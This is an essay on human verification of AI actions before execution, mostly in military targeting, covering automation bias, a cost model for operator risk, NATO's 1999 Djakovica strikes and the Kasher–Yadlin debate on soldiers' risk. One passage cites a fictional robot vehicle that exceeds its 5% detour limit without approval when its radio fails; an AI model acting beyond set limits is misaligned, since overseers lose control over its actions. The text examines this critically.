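# Human verification of consequential AI actions before execution, and what it costs operators in safety

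## What it means to check an AI system's action in advance, and what the check can cost

Human verification of an AI system's action means that a person checks the action before it takes effect and can stop it. Armies, carmakers, factories and mine-clearance teams use such checks where a mistake can kill people, and sometimes the best place to check from is dangerous. Michael Santoro, who writes on AI governance, describes such a case in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Intelligence has linked a threat in a combat zone to a white van, with little other detail. A white van then appears, which may hold explosives or a family's furniture. Suppose that a targeting system proposes to strike it. An analyst on another continent sees the van from above, through the same camera that fed the system. A soldier at the roadside could look through the windscreen, hear voices and ask a neighbour whose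 van it is. The soldier could judge the proposal best, but would be within range of the blast if the van held explosives and they went off.

An action is consequential if any harm it causes is permanent or can be undone only at great cost. Examples are a strike, moving a vehicle into traffic, and declaring a field free of mines. The operator is the person who verifies the action, from any location and whether or not they also steer the machine. Exposure is the operator's chance of death, injury or lasting psychological harm because of their position or task, so someone who watches strikes on a screen in a safe country can have exposure too.

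An operator can fail by approving or not stopping a wrong action (a missed error) or by stopping a right one (a false veto). Verification quality is how often the operator stops wrong actions and lets right ones through. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats this work as signal detection, the psychologists' term for picking out a signal (here, a wrong action) from a background that resembles it. The framing matters because an operator can reduce one kind of failure by committing more of the other, without getting better at telling wrong actions from right ones.

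Checks also differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists humans over the loop, who set objectives and review overall performance. They do not stop individual actions in advance, so this arrangement falls outside verification. The difference between "in" and "on" is greatest under link loss, when the connection between operator and machine fails or an enemy jams it. A system that needs approval then stays idle, while one that can act without it goes ahead. US policy permits either arrangement. As Santoro points out, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not always require a person in the loop.

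### What a working check needs

A check adds value only if the operator knows something that the machine's output does not already contain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for a person who receives advice from an AI. It defines the value of a signal as the most that it could reduce expected loss if someone used it perfectly. The AI's marginal value is then the value of the person's and the AI's signals together minus the value of the person's signal alone. Reversing the subtraction gives the operator's value in a check, which is the value of both signals together minus the value of the machine's signal alone. That value is zero if the machine's signal already contains everything the analyst knows about the van.

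A person reviewing an AI's recommendation can make a worse decision than they would have made without it. Amin and colleagues study what they call correlation neglect, which means treating a machine's recommendation as independent evidence when it rests on the same facts as one's own opinion. For example, an analyst sees a dark shape that might be a rocket tube, the system flags a rocket tube from the same few pixels, and the analyst now believes there are two reasons to strike. In their model, the AI's advice makes the person's decisions worse when the overlap between the two sources is moderate and the AI is weak.

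Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at errors. Combining two judges' answers and confidence levels helps only if they tend to be wrong about different things. Suppose two radiologists are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and share its habits, so that their errors correlate at 0.8, pooling their answers probably gains nothing, but at 0.4 it can help. The general result is believable, but the exact threshold is less so, because the printed formula is an approximation for judges barely better than a coin toss. For two judges who are right 80% of the time, it gives a limit of 3.2, when no correlation can exceed 1. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and beat both in only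 30% of cases. A check that lowers overall accuracy can still be worth having if it stops the rare mistakes that kill people and its needless refusals do little harm.

The operator also needs enough time, which is the easiest requirement to lose. Checking 1,000 proposals at one minute each takes almost 17 hours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how approval of each decision degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Moving the operator "onto the loop", to monitor the system and intervene when needed, reduces the workload, but people are bad at staying alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

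The check also depends on competence, which involves more than expertise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into steps that can fail separately. The relevant cue has to reach the operator, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If a camera never shows the van's interior, the first step fails, and training the operator can't fix it. The last step fails if the operator sees a child's seat through the window and mistakes it for a crate.

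Finally, the veto has to work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires makers of high-risk systems to let the people in charge override the output or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Halting safely is difficult for a car at motorway speed, and more difficult still when the operator is far away. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional robot vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery, with orders to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%, and the robot takes it after its message to the commander fails to get through. Hepworth and colleagues present this as sensible delegation, and perhaps it is, since waiting could kill the patient, but the commander had a say over detours only while the radio worked. Gaube and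 colleagues warn of an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

Even an operator who has all of this may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people both to miss problems that an automated system doesn't flag and to follow the system's advice when it is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes operators who never consult contrary evidence within easy reach (weak bias) from those who know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway (strong bias). One way to measure the tendency, described in the pathology paper *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), is to count the cases in which a person first judges correctly, then switches to the machine's wrong answer. A more reliable machine can make the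 problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites an earlier review in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An operator who has approved 400 correct proposals in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. Explanations from the machine often fail to help; Conti (2026), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, finds designs that push people to verify independently more promising. A closer position gives operators more evidence to consult, which helps somewhat with weak bias but doesn't help with strong bias.

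### What endangers the operator, and from where

An operator near the action may be in danger from an enemy, the machine itself or the surroundings, and these dangers call for different remedies. An enemy looks for the operator and adapts, so longer checks make the operator more likely to be found. A machine is dangerous when it makes a mistake, such as when a robot arm swings the wrong way, so an operator who stops it in time may protect both themselves and someone else. Engineers can also make the machine run more slowly while someone is near it. Surroundings such as traffic or buried explosives do not adapt to the operator, so protective equipment and careful procedure are more dependable against them than against an enemy.

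The operator's position also comes in three kinds. In close-range operation the operator is exposed to the same danger as the machine or its target, like the soldier beside the van. In standoff operation the operator is in the area but beyond the reach of most threats, perhaps on a hill two kilometres away with a telescope. In remote supervision the operator is outside the area and sees only what sensors send over a data link.

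Closeness mostly adds information that nobody thought to build a sensor for. The soldier sees the van from the side as well as from above, hears an argument or a radio, and may know that this street fills with delivery vans every Thursday. The link is also short, so a shouted order or a hand on a switch has no transmission delay and is hard to jam.

Santoro makes a serious argument against last-moment checks altogether. He holds that human overrides are least reliable in the highest-stakes settings. If the cues that guide a soldier's judgement are systematic, he argues, designers can put them into a model; if the situation is too new for a model, a tired person under pressure will hardly do better. He would have people fix the balance between kinds of error at the design stage, and have operators watch for signs that the whole system is malfunctioning. The argument is strong against an operator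 "with no more information than the system itself possesses", which is largely true of the distant analyst. It is weaker against the soldier at the roadside, because a model can use only the cues that its sensors collect, and a person in another place picks up different ones.

Being close to the scene also has drawbacks, starting with less time to decide. The clearest measure comes from police work that involves no AI. A paper on training police cadets where to look, also titled *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, recounts an experiment in which suspects with guns pointed at the ground needed 360 milliseconds on average to raise them, aim and fire. Officers whose weapons were already aimed at the suspect needed 380 milliseconds to fire back, so an officer who waits for certainty is likely to be shot at first. The distant analyst can leave the van alone for an hour, but the soldier may have less than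 a minute. The soldier is also the one harmed by a false veto if the van does hold a bomb, whereas a missed error harms whoever was inside. Fear and a night without sleep may also impair the judgment of the person with the best view.

### When moving closer is worth the risk

A small calculation helps to keep these gains and losses in proportion. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, and Δ*d* the increase in the share of wrong actions that the operator stops after moving closer. *H* is the harm that one wrong action does. Δ*r* is the added chance, per action, that the operator comes to harm, and *L* is the weight of that harm. Leaving false vetoes aside for the moment, moving closer reduces expected harm when

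*p* × Δ*d* × *H* > Δ*r* × *L*

If 50 of 1,000 proposed actions (5%) are wrong, a remote operator who catches 60% of them stops 30. At close range, the same operator catches 80% and stops 40. If each wrong action would harm one bystander, and *H* equals *L*, the expected harm to operators equals the additional harm prevented when working at close range adds a risk of 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1% per action. Over the 1,000 actions, an average of ten operators would then be harmed to spare ten bystanders.

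A 1% risk of harm per action is enormous for a job, since someone who took it a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of being harmed at least once. Under the model, moving closer can therefore be worthwhile at levels of danger that few employers would tolerate. But the result depends heavily on *p*. If the system is wrong in 0.5% of cases instead of 5%, the break-even risk drops to 0.1%, and it falls further as the system improves, which weakens the case for moving closer. The risk is also counted per action, so if an operator makes one dangerous journey and checks fifty proposals at the end of it, the risk of the journey is divided among all fifty.

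False vetoes change the sum more than one might expect, because right actions are so much more common than wrong ones (950 against 50 in the example). Write Δ*f* for the change in the share of right actions that the operator stops, and *V* for the harm of stopping one: an attacker who gets away, a patient who waits. The condition becomes

*p* × Δ*d* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × Δ*f* × *V* > Δ*r* × *L*

Suppose the remote operator stops 2% of right actions, and the same operator at close range, who sees better but is more nervous, stops 4%. Moving closer then adds 19 false vetoes along with the 10 extra catches. If a false veto does a tenth of the harm of a wrong action, the break-even risk falls from 1% to 0.81%. If it does a little more than half as much harm, moving closer does more harm than good even if the operator is in no danger.

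In signal detection terms, an operator's results depend both on how well they can tell right actions from wrong ones and on how readily they refuse. An operator can therefore stop more wrong actions without judging them any better. Refusing more often can by itself raise the share of wrong actions stopped from 60% to 80%, though in the standard model with bell-shaped curves it also raises false vetoes from 2% to about 7%. A supervisor can get the same shift by changing the instructions given to a remote operator, without sending anyone near the van. The added danger of sending someone there is worth accepting only if it improves their ability to tell right actions from wrong ones.

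Fear can make Δ*d* negative. The evidence comes from shooting tasks in which people made the decision themselves, so it applies imperfectly to checking an AI's decision. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, 36 police officers faced suspects on video who either fired at them or surrendered. In one condition a cannon could shoot small plastic bullets back at the officers, and the anxiety made them more inclined to shoot. *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* reports two studies in which an opponent drew either a gun or a phone, with or without the threat of an electric shock. Under threat, participants responded faster and more accurately to the gun. In the larger study they also shot more often at the phone, but the smaller study found no clear effect on this error. However, military personnel in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses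 to acute stress and uncertainty* decided sooner and with less confidence under threat of shock, but were no worse at telling friend from foe.

Fear may change how readily people fire more than how well they see, which would be consistent with all three results. An operator who fears the target would then approve too many actions. An operator who fears the machine would presumably stop it too often, though none of these experiments tested that.

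The table shows several versions of the example. Each has 1,000 actions, 5% of them wrong, with *H* equal to *L* and a false veto one tenth as harmful as a wrong action. The remote operator stops 60% of wrong actions and 2% of right ones, except in the last two rows, where better equipment or more time raises the share of wrong actions stopped.

| What changes | Extra wrong actions stopped by moving closer | Extra right actions stopped by moving closer | Break-even added risk per action |
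|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sees better at close range | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Operator sees better but is nervous | 10 | 19 | 0.81% |
| Operator sees no better and refuses more | 10 | 49 | 0.51%, but new instructions to a remote operator do the same |
| Fear of the target makes the operator approve more | −5 | −9 | none: the move does harm |
| Remote operator now stops 75% of wrong actions | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25% |
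| Remote operator now stops 80% of wrong actions | 0 | 0 | none: the move gains nothing |

Designers have the most room to improve the conditions in the last two rows. A second camera at street level, a microphone, or permission to wait can let the remote operator check almost as well as the soldier at the roadside would, which weakens the reason for sending anyone there. Waiting is the easiest of these to provide, because a remote operator usually has time that an operator under threat does not. Better sensors improve the check less if only the machine receives their data, or if the operator and the machine both rely on the same new data and misread it in the same way.

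In practice, Δ*d* is the hardest term to estimate. Measuring it properly would require operators in both positions to judge the same proposals, and someone to establish later which proposals were wrong.

No measurement can settle the values of *H* and *L*. Setting them equal, as the worked example does, assumes that harm to an operator matters morally as much as the same harm to a bystander. Someone who thinks an operator's life should count twice as much gets a break-even risk of 0.5% in the basic case. Someone who thinks it should count half as much, perhaps because the operator took the job knowing the danger, gets 2%. Military ethicists dispute how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in the same way. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, meaning the steps that circumstances allow, to verify targets and spare civilians. It leaves open how much danger to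 the attacker's own people counts as a circumstance.

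## Bombing from above 15,000 feet: Kosovo, 1999, and the legal duty to verify targets

NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 raised the question of whether an attacker may accept weaker identification of targets to keep its own aircrew safe. The war involved no AI, but lawyers afterwards argued this question in unusual detail. From 24 March to early June, NATO bombed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro), with the declared aim of ending Yugoslav abuses against ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Most of the dispute is in two documents from June 2000. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor* is a committee's advice to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to investigate NATO. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) accuses NATO of breaking the law of war. The committee put the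 campaign at 10,484 strike sorties (flights to attack a target) and about 500 civilian deaths. NATO lost two aircraft, and enemy fire killed none of its people.

### The altitude floor

At first NATO ordered its aircraft to stay above 15,000 feet (about 4.6 kilometres). Brigadier General Daniel Leaf, who presented NATO's account of the Djakovica attack, said Yugoslav anti-aircraft guns could reach 13,000 feet. The minimum altitude therefore kept crews just out of their range.

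Flying high made some kinds of target harder to identify than others. NATO officials told Amnesty International that a crew at 15,000 feet could confirm that a building was the one in the plan, but could not tell whether civilians had moved close to it. Analysts had done most of the checking for a bridge or a barracks before take-off, but a pilot who came across vehicles on a road had to do all the checking from the cockpit.

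NATO denied that high flying had increased civilian casualties, and said that crews had broken off many attacks when they could not identify the target. Altitude can also make weapons less accurate. The law article *Precision Air Warfare* notes that a heavily defended target may force an attacker to release a weapon from higher up than is ideal. Laser guidance reduces that problem, but it does not help crews tell a tractor from a troop carrier.

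### The Djakovica convoy, 14 April 1999

On the morning of 14 April, pilots over western Kosovo saw a line of burning villages advancing south-east. According to the committee's reconstruction, an F-16 pilot noticed three dark green vehicles of the same shape near the latest house to catch fire. He took them for troop carriers whose crews were about to burn the next house. At about 11:10 he bombed the lead vehicle, passed on the coordinates and left to refuel. A second F-16 arrived at about 11:35. Its pilot studied the area for over ten minutes, judged that some large vehicles beside a group of buildings were probably military, and dropped a bomb there at 11:48.

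Survivors described the same events to Amnesty International. The first bomb hit a tractor at the head of a column of Albanian villagers, many of whom Serbian police had driven from their homes the day before. Police then told people to shelter in a nearby house. Between 100 and 300 people were in the house or its yard, along with about seven tractors, when the second attack came. A NATO drone had filmed the site between the two bombs, but NATO's account leaves it unclear whether anyone looked at the footage before the second pilot attacked.

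Meanwhile another pilot had found more than 100 vehicles on the main road south-east of the town. The first 20 looked alike from the air and kept a steady pace and spacing, as a military column would. The airborne command post took extra steps, which NATO did not disclose, to validate the target, and the bombing began at 12:19. At about 12:40 the air operations centre in Italy raised a doubt, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. The last bombs in the committee's timeline fell between 12:35 and 12:45, and an order to suspend the attack followed at around 13:00. Crews with binoculars then reported military vehicles mixed with others of various colours that might be civilian, and NATO ended the attack.

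The committee estimated that the whole episode killed 70 to 75 civilians and injured about 100. Leaf conceded only that the bombs might have harmed civilians, and suggested that Serb forces had also attacked the column. Accounts also differ on whether military vehicles were travelling with the villagers. Several survivors who described the convoy to Amnesty International mentioned none, but the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe later described a military escort at the front and rear of one convoy.

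The people who raised the doubt that stopped the bombing were the farthest away. They had no better view than the pilots, but they knew how the Yugoslav army normally moved. Crews with binoculars got the better view needed to settle the doubt, though NATO's account does not say that they flew any lower to get it. The attacking aircraft's own cockpit video was also better evidence than what the pilots saw in flight. Leaf said that the vehicles had looked military to the naked eye from the air, but that the video showed what might be tractors when played on a large screen, and that the pilots agreed when they watched it. Most of the attacking aircraft were single-seat F-16s, whose pilots had to identify the target while flying at several hundred miles an hour.

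Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air forces, recalled in a BBC documentary that the pilots themselves had asked to fly lower. They wanted the airborne controllers who find targets for other aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet, and attacking aircraft to dive to 8,000 feet and climb back. They accepted that this raised their own risk significantly, because none of them wanted to hit "a tractor full of refugees again". NATO then required crews to confirm by eye that no civilians were in the target area, and in the second half of the campaign some aircraft flew as low as 6,000 feet. Short also forbade attacks on military vehicles mixed with civilian ones, though Human Rights Watch could not establish when that order took effect.

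Nobody can say how much the lower altitude helped, because NATO changed several rules at once and the fighting changed too. Civilian deaths continued. On 13 May NATO bombed displaced Albanians at the village of Koriša, killing at least 48 by the committee's figures. Amnesty International attributes the attack to faulty or outdated intelligence, which a pilot at 6,000 feet might not have been able to correct.

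### What "everything feasible" means

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimize, harm to civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids them to launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." If it becomes apparent during the attack that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend it. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit.

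The United States, whose aircraft flew nearly 80% of the strike sorties, had not ratified the Protocol. Amnesty International considers these rules customary law, which binds every state, and the committee also assessed the campaign under Article 57.

The Protocol does not define "feasible". When Britain ratified it in 1998, it stated that it took the word to mean what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Several other NATO members made similar statements. The phrase "military considerations" is broad enough to include the loss of a pilot, though the definition does not mention the safety of the attacker's forces.

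When states adopted the article, some delegations wanted "feasible" to take account of the success of military operations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, called that criterion too broad because it could override the duty to civilians. The ICRC also wrote that even slight doubt about a target obliges planners to seek more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. At Djakovica, that standard would have required the check through binoculars to happen before the first bomb was dropped.

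### Whether the attacker's safety counts

The committee called the duty to verify "high but not absolute" and left commanders and aircrew some discretion over which available resources to use. In a passage on environmental damage, it accepted that a commander choosing between weapons or methods may consider the risk to his own forces. For this it cited A.P.V. Rogers's *Zero-casualty warfare* (2000), by a former head of the British Army's legal services. But it listed among the unresolved questions how far a commander must expose his own forces to danger to limit civilian harm. It suggested leaving such judgements to the "reasonable military commander", and conceded that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the values differently. (Philosophers dispute the moral side of this, notably over a proposal by Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin.)

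The break-even risk depends heavily on those values. Suppose that one in 1,000 convoys chosen for attack is civilian, that a low pass would catch half of these mistakes, and that each mistake kills 70 people, as at Djakovica. The first two figures are invented, and nobody published the real ones. If a pilot's life counts the same as a villager's, the low pass is worthwhile up to an added risk of death of 0.001 × 0.5 × 70 = 0.035, or 3.5%. If a typical mistake kills five people, the limit is 0.25%. Two aircraft were lost in 10,484 strike sorties, or about 0.02% per sortie, and both pilots survived. Low passes would have been more dangerous than that, but even ten times the risk would have been under the lower limit.

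The committee found nothing inherently unlawful in setting a minimum altitude above the reach of air defences. It accepted that crews at 15,000 feet might not have been able to verify a target with the naked eye, but thought modern technology had let NATO meet its duty "in the vast majority of cases". It also argued that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not prove them inadequate.

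That argument is weaker than it looks, because a low rate of disasters across a whole campaign may only mean that most targets were bridges, barracks and other fixed sites, which analysts had checked in advance. It is poor evidence of how well pilots could tell a tractor from a truck. Judging that would require knowing how many of the vehicles that pilots wanted to bomb were civilian, and how many of those mistakes someone caught in time. In the Djakovica case, most of the useful technology was a video that helped only at the press briefing, after the strike.

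For Djakovica, the committee thought that the aircrews could have benefited from flying lower for a look early on, but that neither they nor their commanders had been reckless enough to face criminal charges. It also said that the attack stopped as soon as anyone suspected that civilians were present. This fits poorly with its own timeline, in which about twenty minutes passed between the doubt raised from Italy and the order to suspend the attack, and bombs may still have been falling during the first five.

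The finding is also narrower than an acquittal. Under the tribunal's law, an unlawful attack is a crime only if it is intentional or reckless, so a careless failure to verify a target could breach Article 57 without being a crime. In its closing recommendation, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2000), the committee wrote that in every case "either the law is not sufficiently clear or investigations are unlikely" to produce enough evidence. The committee had worked entirely from documents, and CBS News reported that it had not interviewed anyone who directed or carried out the bombing. According to a campaign group's statement circulated by the United Nations (2000), the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she would not investigate. IWPR reported that she answered Amnesty's criticism partly by saying that a prosecutor, unlike Amnesty, needs evidence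 that can survive a trial. That is fair, but it does not settle whether NATO did everything feasible to verify its targets.

Amnesty International says the 15,000-foot floor made full compliance with the duty to verify targets "virtually impossible", and that NATO should have had the later precautions in place from the first day. That overstates the difficulty, given the attacks that crews broke off and what other crews saw through binoculars. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a glance from a fast single-seat jet at that height was not enough to justify bombing a line of vehicles. If a crew couldn't safely get a better look, either someone else had to get one or the crew had to call off the attack.

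NATO officials said that they gave no warnings of attacks because a warning might endanger the aircraft. Amnesty also pointed out that NATO gave no warnings of its cruise missile attacks, where crew safety could not be the reason because the missiles carry no crew.

Force protection might also enter the law through proportionality, if an attacker could count the safety of its own troops as a military advantage to weigh against civilian deaths. Lawyers disagree about this more than about its role in deciding which precautions are feasible. The argument works for some targets, such as an anti-aircraft gun, because destroying it makes the next pilot safer, which is a concrete and direct gain from the attack. Bombing a convoy from 15,000 feet instead of 5,000 brings no such gain, because the added safety comes from the altitude, and the pilot would be safer still not attacking at all.

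### When checking is too dangerous

Rogers offers a way to resolve the dispute, in a passage that Amnesty International quotes. If a target is important enough, commanders may accept more risk to the crew to have it properly identified. Otherwise, they may set a minimum altitude, and the crew need not fly below it to verify the target. But Rogers writes that "the attack should not be carried out" if getting close enough to verify the target is too dangerous, attacking without verification creates a real danger to civilians, and calling off the attack would not put the crew or friendly forces in immediate danger.

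The hard cases are those in which holding back endangers someone. Rogers's conditions mention only the crew and friendly forces, but the F-16 pilot at Djakovica thought he was protecting villagers whose homes were about to burn. In his view, wrongly vetoing the strike would also have harmed civilians. Such urgency affects how much checking is feasible, but it is not evidence that an unidentified vehicle is military.

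Instead of cancelling an attack, a crew may be able to use another sensor or wait. Either might have helped when a railway bridge at Grdelica was bombed two days before Djakovica. The attacker launched the bomb from miles away and guided it using a five-inch screen, on which a passenger train appeared only seconds before impact. A second bomb, aimed at the other end of the bridge, hit the train again. At least ten people died. Flying lower during the attack might not have helped, since there was so little time to react. Amnesty International suggests that an aircraft could have flown along the line beforehand, and that the attacker could then have waited for the train to cross. The bridge was a fixed target, so it could have been bombed later. The committee disagreed about whether launching the second bomb was reckless, but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

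Suppose an AI system proposes a convoy as a target, and air defences make it too dangerous for a piloted aircraft to descend and check. Article 57 puts the duty on the people who plan or decide the attack, so they cannot pass it to the system. They can use the system's output as evidence, and the committee expected commanders to use the technical means they have. But a proposal based on vehicle shape, spacing and speed gives them roughly the same information the pilots at Djakovica had, and a high confidence score computed from those features adds no new information. The ICRC, in its online casebook, accepts that electronic target recognition may promote respect for the law, but warns that it can give the people applying the rules "an illusion of diminished responsibility".

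The obvious next step is to send a drone below the 15,000-foot floor. The danger that justified the floor in 1999 was mainly to aircrew, and a drone has no crew on board. An attacker with spare drones would therefore find it hard to argue that a closer look was not feasible. The pictures have to reach a person who can veto the strike, and that person should also be able to ask whether the enemy moves like this at all, as the operations centre in Italy did.

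If no drone is available, the attacker may be able to follow the convoy until it stops and people get out. Using a smaller bomb where the road is otherwise empty can spare bystanders, but it would still kill the family on the tractor. Cratering the road ahead might stop the column without anyone having to identify each vehicle, provided nobody is on that stretch. If none of this works and no one's life depends on the strike, the attacker should cancel it, as Rogers says.

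Some of the checking can also happen before the war. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (2026) argues that the United States falls short of Article 57 because the Pentagon does not specifically require its targeting algorithms to recognize aid workers. Aid workers often travel in organized convoys and armoured vehicles and use a lot of radio, so a system trained mainly on threats can mistake them for soldiers. The essay proposes pass/fail tests in which a system must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem such as the red cross is present. It also proposes that commanders certify, before using a system, that someone has validated it for local conditions. These precautions take few resources and expose no one to enemy fire. The emblem tests would have done little at Djakovica, because farmers on tractors carry no emblem. Validation for local conditions might have done more,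 if the test set had included columns of refugees.

An AI system can also propose targets faster than an attacker can check them. If it proposes 200 convoys and the attacker has enough drones to inspect only ten that afternoon, the commander might say that verifying the rest was not feasible. That is a weak defense under the committee's reading of the law, which requires commanders to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. An attacker who acquires the means to find far more targets than it can check has arguably already failed in that duty. Existing law requires someone to do everything feasible to verify each target, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Whether to require such approval is under discussion in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons.

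## How much risk soldiers owe civilians: the Kasher–Yadlin proposal and its critics

The duty to do everything feasible does not specify how much danger an army must accept to find out whom it is about to kill. In 2005 Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, proposed an answer as part of a doctrine for fighting terrorists. The doctrine and the replies to it address when a commander may refuse to send someone closer to look, which is also the decision in the white van case. They do not discuss AI.

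### Why a soldier might come first

In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) argue that a democratic state's highest duty is to protect its citizens' lives. Soldiers are citizens in uniform, so the state still owes them this duty, though military service limits it. Kasher and Yadlin imagine a soldier asking what justifies the danger of a mission. They think protecting the country's population from attack is a good enough answer. But they think the state has no good answer for any part of the danger that comes only from trying to spare the terrorists' neighbours, for example by sending soldiers in to tell them apart from the terrorists.

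Civilians living near terrorists also have a claim to protection, but Kasher and Yadlin limit it according to whether the state has effective control, meaning established authority over a territory and the ability to exercise it. They argue that a state must protect everyone in territory it controls, whatever their nationality. Where it lacks control, it cannot police the territory, and the terrorists who chose to fight from among civilians bear the primary responsibility for the resulting deaths. Kasher and Yadlin therefore set an order of priority for minimizing deaths: the state's own civilians, uninvolved foreigners under its control, its soldiers, and then uninvolved people outside its control. Most of the dispute is over the order of the last two groups.

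Kasher and Yadlin pair the ranking with limits on what soldiers may do for their own safety. They require attacks to be proportionate, and want armies to warn civilians, choose precise weapons and sometimes postpone a strike. In one of their examples, a terrorist shelters in a building with civilians inside. Bombing it would cause heavy civilian harm, and an infantry raid would put soldiers in great danger. Kasher and Yadlin would send an armoured tractor to start knocking down the walls, so that the civilians leave and the terrorist surrenders. The example assumes, a little conveniently, that people can get out of a collapsing building unhurt, but looking for equipment that removes the dilemma is sensible.

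The doctrine departs from an older view that, as Jeff McMahan describes it, requires soldiers to accept greater risk to themselves up to some threshold. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) puts that threshold at the point where the mission would fail, and objects that soldiers' lives then matter only because the mission needs them. Kasher and Yadlin are right that soldiers are owed more than that, but this doesn't settle whether soldiers are owed priority over the people they might kill by mistake.

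### The kibbutz test

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009). Their guideline, as Rocker (2009) quoted it in *Bombing civilians*, was to fight among the other side's noncombatants "with the same care as if your citizens were noncombatants."

They test it with a hypothetical case. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, has captured Manara, an Israeli kibbutz, and the Israeli army must retake it. In the first version, the people inside are Israelis, and the soldiers should clearly take some risks to avoid killing them. In the second, they are American Jews who came to support Israel, and in the third, Americans who came to protest against it. In the last, the residents have escaped and Hezbollah has brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields. None of these changes seems to reduce the care the soldiers owe the people inside.

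Kasher and Yadlin answered in The New York Review of Books that the kibbutz is in Israel and so under its effective control, and that in such places the army should act like a police force and no civilian deaths are acceptable. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army with effective control of a place would not have to attack it. Kasher and Yadlin later defined control as the ability to impose the state's will, "even through battle". That covers the kibbutz, but a strong army can often impose its will by battle on enemy territory as well. The distinction between the kibbutz and enemy territory must then rest on established authority, and it is hard to see why legal authority over a place should decide how much care soldiers take to avoid harming the people there.

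The appeal to special duties is more persuasive. Shlomo Avineri, a political scientist, objected that no elected government could endanger its soldiers for enemy civilians as it would for its own. Margalit and Walzer concede much of this. Israel sent commandos to Entebbe in Uganda to rescue hostages, and would have had no duty to do the same for foreigners. But rescuing people differs from not killing them, and an attacker must take care not to kill civilians, whoever they are. Kasher and Yadlin would say that the terrorists created the danger to their neighbours by choosing where to fight. But primary responsibility "is not sole responsibility", as Walzer (2016) writes in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, and the soldiers still choose how to attack.

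Both sides agree that soldiers must accept some burden to spare civilians. Kasher and Yadlin hold that this burden need not include danger, and point to more than 150,000 warning calls that Israel made during its 2008–09 operation in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer reply that some people always stay behind because they are ill, are caring for someone ill, fear looters or have nowhere to go. An army therefore has to check whether the civilians have left, which will probably put soldiers at risk.

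A letter by the political scientist Zeev Sternhell, printed next to Avineri's, describes such a case. In January 2009 tank shells hit the home of a Gaza physician, Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish, and killed three of his daughters and a niece. According to Sternhell, the defence ministry blamed the doctor for ignoring warnings to evacuate and wrote that troops had seen figures on the third floor whom they suspected of directing sniper fire. Phone warnings, however many, cannot establish whether a person at a window is a spotter or a member of the family. Sternhell blames the new doctrine for the shelling, though Margalit and Walzer thought the army's official position was closer to their own view.

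Walzer also argues that Kasher and Yadlin have already conceded that soldiers must sometimes take more risk to spare civilians, because they accept proportionality. Sometimes the form of attack that is safest for the soldiers would kill too many civilians to be proportionate, so the soldiers must use a more dangerous one. Kasher and Yadlin could answer that the army should call off the attack instead. That answer works if the attack can wait, but not if it is needed to save the state's own citizens, whom they rank first. In those cases they seem committed to some added risk for the soldiers.

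### Comparing the two risks

Neither side said how much risk soldiers should accept. In *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2011) compares fighting house to house with attacking from a distance by artillery, aircraft or drone. He divides the danger that staying back adds for civilians by the danger that going closer adds for soldiers, and calls the result the risk transfer ratio. If the ratio is above one, soldiers who stay back add more danger for civilians than they avoid themselves.

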